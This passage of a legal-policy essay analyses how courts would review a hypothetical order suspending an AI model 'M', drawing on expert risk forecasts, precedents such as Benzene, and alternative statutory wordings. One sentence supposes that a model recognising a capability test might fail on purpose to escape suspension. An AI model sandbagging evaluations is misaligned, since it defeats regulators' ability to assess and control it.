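The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

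The models in *Huntsman* differed 3,000-fold, more than any of these, and EPA still won. The Secretary would cite that, but the comparison is imperfect because EPA could test both curves against data on the same workers, and nobody can test a forecast of extinction that way. Group medians also don't show how much individuals disagree. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders*, the middle 90% of extinction forecasts in the 2022 tournament ranged from about one in a million to 37%, a nearly 400,000-fold gap.

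The size of the gap also matters less than whether the legal limit falls within it. In *Huntsman*, EPA's limit of 100 in a million lay between the two models' estimates, so EPA had to defend its choice of model. In the table, the same limit lies between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates for both 2030 forecasts, but both groups' estimates for 2100 are far above it. A Secretary who asked about 2100 could therefore rely on either group, but one who asked about 2030 would have to explain why the experts are more believable than people with better forecasting records.

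The newest surveys haven't settled this. In 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people by 2030 if the technology advances rapidly, and 0.08% if it advances slowly. Experts and superforecasters were much closer to each other on the chance of a smaller event by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, with medians of 62% and 70%. But that agreement is weak evidence about the risk of an event that kills a million people.

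A Secretary who wanted a higher number could cite *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, those who rated the risk from dangerous AI capabilities put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval indicates how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, so it is not a range for the true risk. The figure also doesn't fit a statute about a million deaths, because the survey also counted $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy, as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues caution that their results "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". If the Secretary presented 21.5% as the best estimate and left out the lower ones, the developer would cite *Maine Lobstermen*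 against the order.

A more serious weakness of Record B is that the experts judged a whole class of systems. EPA lost the MDI case for a similar reason, after modelling a solid as if it were a standard gas. If twenty models are as capable as M and share the risk equally, M's share is 0.05%, or 500 expected deaths. Many of M's users would also move to the other nineteen if it were suspended. A court would probably set aside an order based on Record B alone. The Secretary would do much better with both records, using the tests to show what sets M apart and the forecasts to show that informed people take the danger seriously.

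### The Secretary's reasons

The Secretary must also explain why the evidence justifies this particular order. The developer will argue that a milder measure, such as limiting M to vetted users or requiring stronger safeguards, would have removed most of the danger. If the statute allows conditions as well as suspension, suspending M without considering conditions would repeat NHTSA's mistake with airbags.

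An earlier clearance could also make the order harder to defend. Forkast reports that the US government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for public release in June 2026 under a voluntary testing framework. If the Secretary had cleared M in the same way, *Fox* would require the Secretary to explain what had changed.

These rules are the same as before June 2024, but the Secretary should now write the order differently. Under Chevron, the department could have defended its view that 1% is too much as a reasonable reading of "unreasonable". The safer course now is to state that the statute leaves this choice to the Secretary and explain why 10,000 expected deaths outweigh the benefits lost in a year without M.

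### Vacating the order or leaving it in force

If the developer wins, the court will normally vacate the order, as it would have done before June 2024. The court could instead leave the order in force while the Secretary repairs it. The case for this is strongest when the only error is a missing explanation and the developer plans to publish M's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. After publication, anyone could copy M, and no later order could recall the copies. If M runs only on the developer's own servers, the Secretary can suspend it again, so vacating the order does less lasting damage.

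An early ruling may matter more than the final one. Nearly seven months passed between Hegseth's determination and the D.C. Circuit's decision on Claude. If M's case took as long, more than half of its suspension would be over before the court decided, so the developer would ask the court to pause the order immediately. The judges would have to weigh the harm on each side before they had studied the evidence closely.

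### How other wording would change the result

Congress could have written the test in many other ways:

| Wording | Who decides how much risk is enough | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "will cause catastrophic harm" | Congress has decided that the harm must at least be probable, on the most likely reading | Loses | Loses |
| "will endanger the public" | Unclear: the court decides that an unproved risk can count, but perhaps also the minimum | Probably wins | Doubtful |
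| "presents a significant risk" | The Secretary, who must show that such a risk probably exists | Could win | Probably loses |
| "presents an unreasonable risk, as determined by the Secretary" | The Secretary, within outer limits | Wins if well explained | Better placed, but M's share is still a problem |
| "has at least a 1% chance of killing a million people within five years" | Congress | Loses, because it contains no estimate | Could win if the experts had judged M itself |

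The burden of proof in *Benzene* makes it hard for the Secretary to show a "significant risk." Suppose a 1% chance of catastrophe counts as significant. The experts' median estimate of 1% means that about half of them put the risk at 1% or more and about half at 1% or less. That is weak support for a finding that a significant risk is more likely than not.

The words "as determined by the Secretary" shift the most authority from the court to the agency. They delegate the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to the Secretary, so the developer can no longer ask the judges for the best reading of the phrase. Before June 2024 the Secretary hardly needed these words, because the ambiguity of "unreasonable" gave him nearly the same authority. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Supreme Court Opens the Door* (2024), from a group that campaigns against regulation, describes the change as one from implied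 to express authority. Congress could go further. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that courts could not use the APA to review a decision to fire a CIA employee, because the statute let the director fire employees whenever he "shall deem" it advisable.

A stated threshold takes the policy question away from both the court and the Secretary. It also favours the weaker record, because Record B gives a probability without any evidence about M, while Record A has direct evidence about M but no probability. The Secretary would have to commission an estimate and defend a single number that nobody can check. Congress could avoid this by defining the threshold as a capability, such as carrying out a specified attack without human help. Record A would then easily meet the threshold, but a model that recognized the test might escape suspension by failing on purpose.

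### The case for strict review and the case for lenient review

A court can wrongly uphold the suspension of a harmless model or wrongly release a dangerous one. Those who favour strict review can point out that wrongly upholding a suspension may also lead to deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that rapid AI progress could mean over a million fewer deaths from disease.

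By a rough calculation, the order could do about as much harm as good. A one-year order removes about a fifth of a five-year risk, so it prevents at most 2,000 of the 10,000 expected deaths. If faster AI progress would save 100,000 lives a year, and suspending M delayed that progress by a week, about 1,900 more people would die. If M accounted for only a twentieth of the risk, the order would prevent only 100 expected deaths and do far more harm than good. These inputs are guesses, but they show that suspending a model isn't necessarily the safe choice.

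Strict review also protects against misuse. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and an official with the power to suspend models could punish others in the same way. Lenient review does not reliably favour safety either. A later Secretary who wanted to clear a dangerous model could ask for the same deference, just as EPA can ask for it now that the agency proposes to drop its risk-based ethylene oxide limits.

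The best argument for lenient review is that wrongly suspending M is easier to correct than wrongly leaving it on the market. The developer can start selling M again after a mistaken suspension, but nobody can undo a million deaths. The evidence that a strict court would require may not exist until after the first disaster. Strict review also gives judges more opportunity for the partisan voting that Miles and Sunstein found.

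This argument is convincing for a first, short suspension but weakens with each renewal. A year is long enough to test whether people can get around M's safeguards and to compare its behavior in tests with its behavior in controlled use. A court could reasonably uphold a first suspension on Record A despite those gaps, then reject a renewal if they remained. Lenient review is harder to defend for Record B, even for a first suspension, because that record contains nothing about M that the developer could fix or the Secretary could retest.
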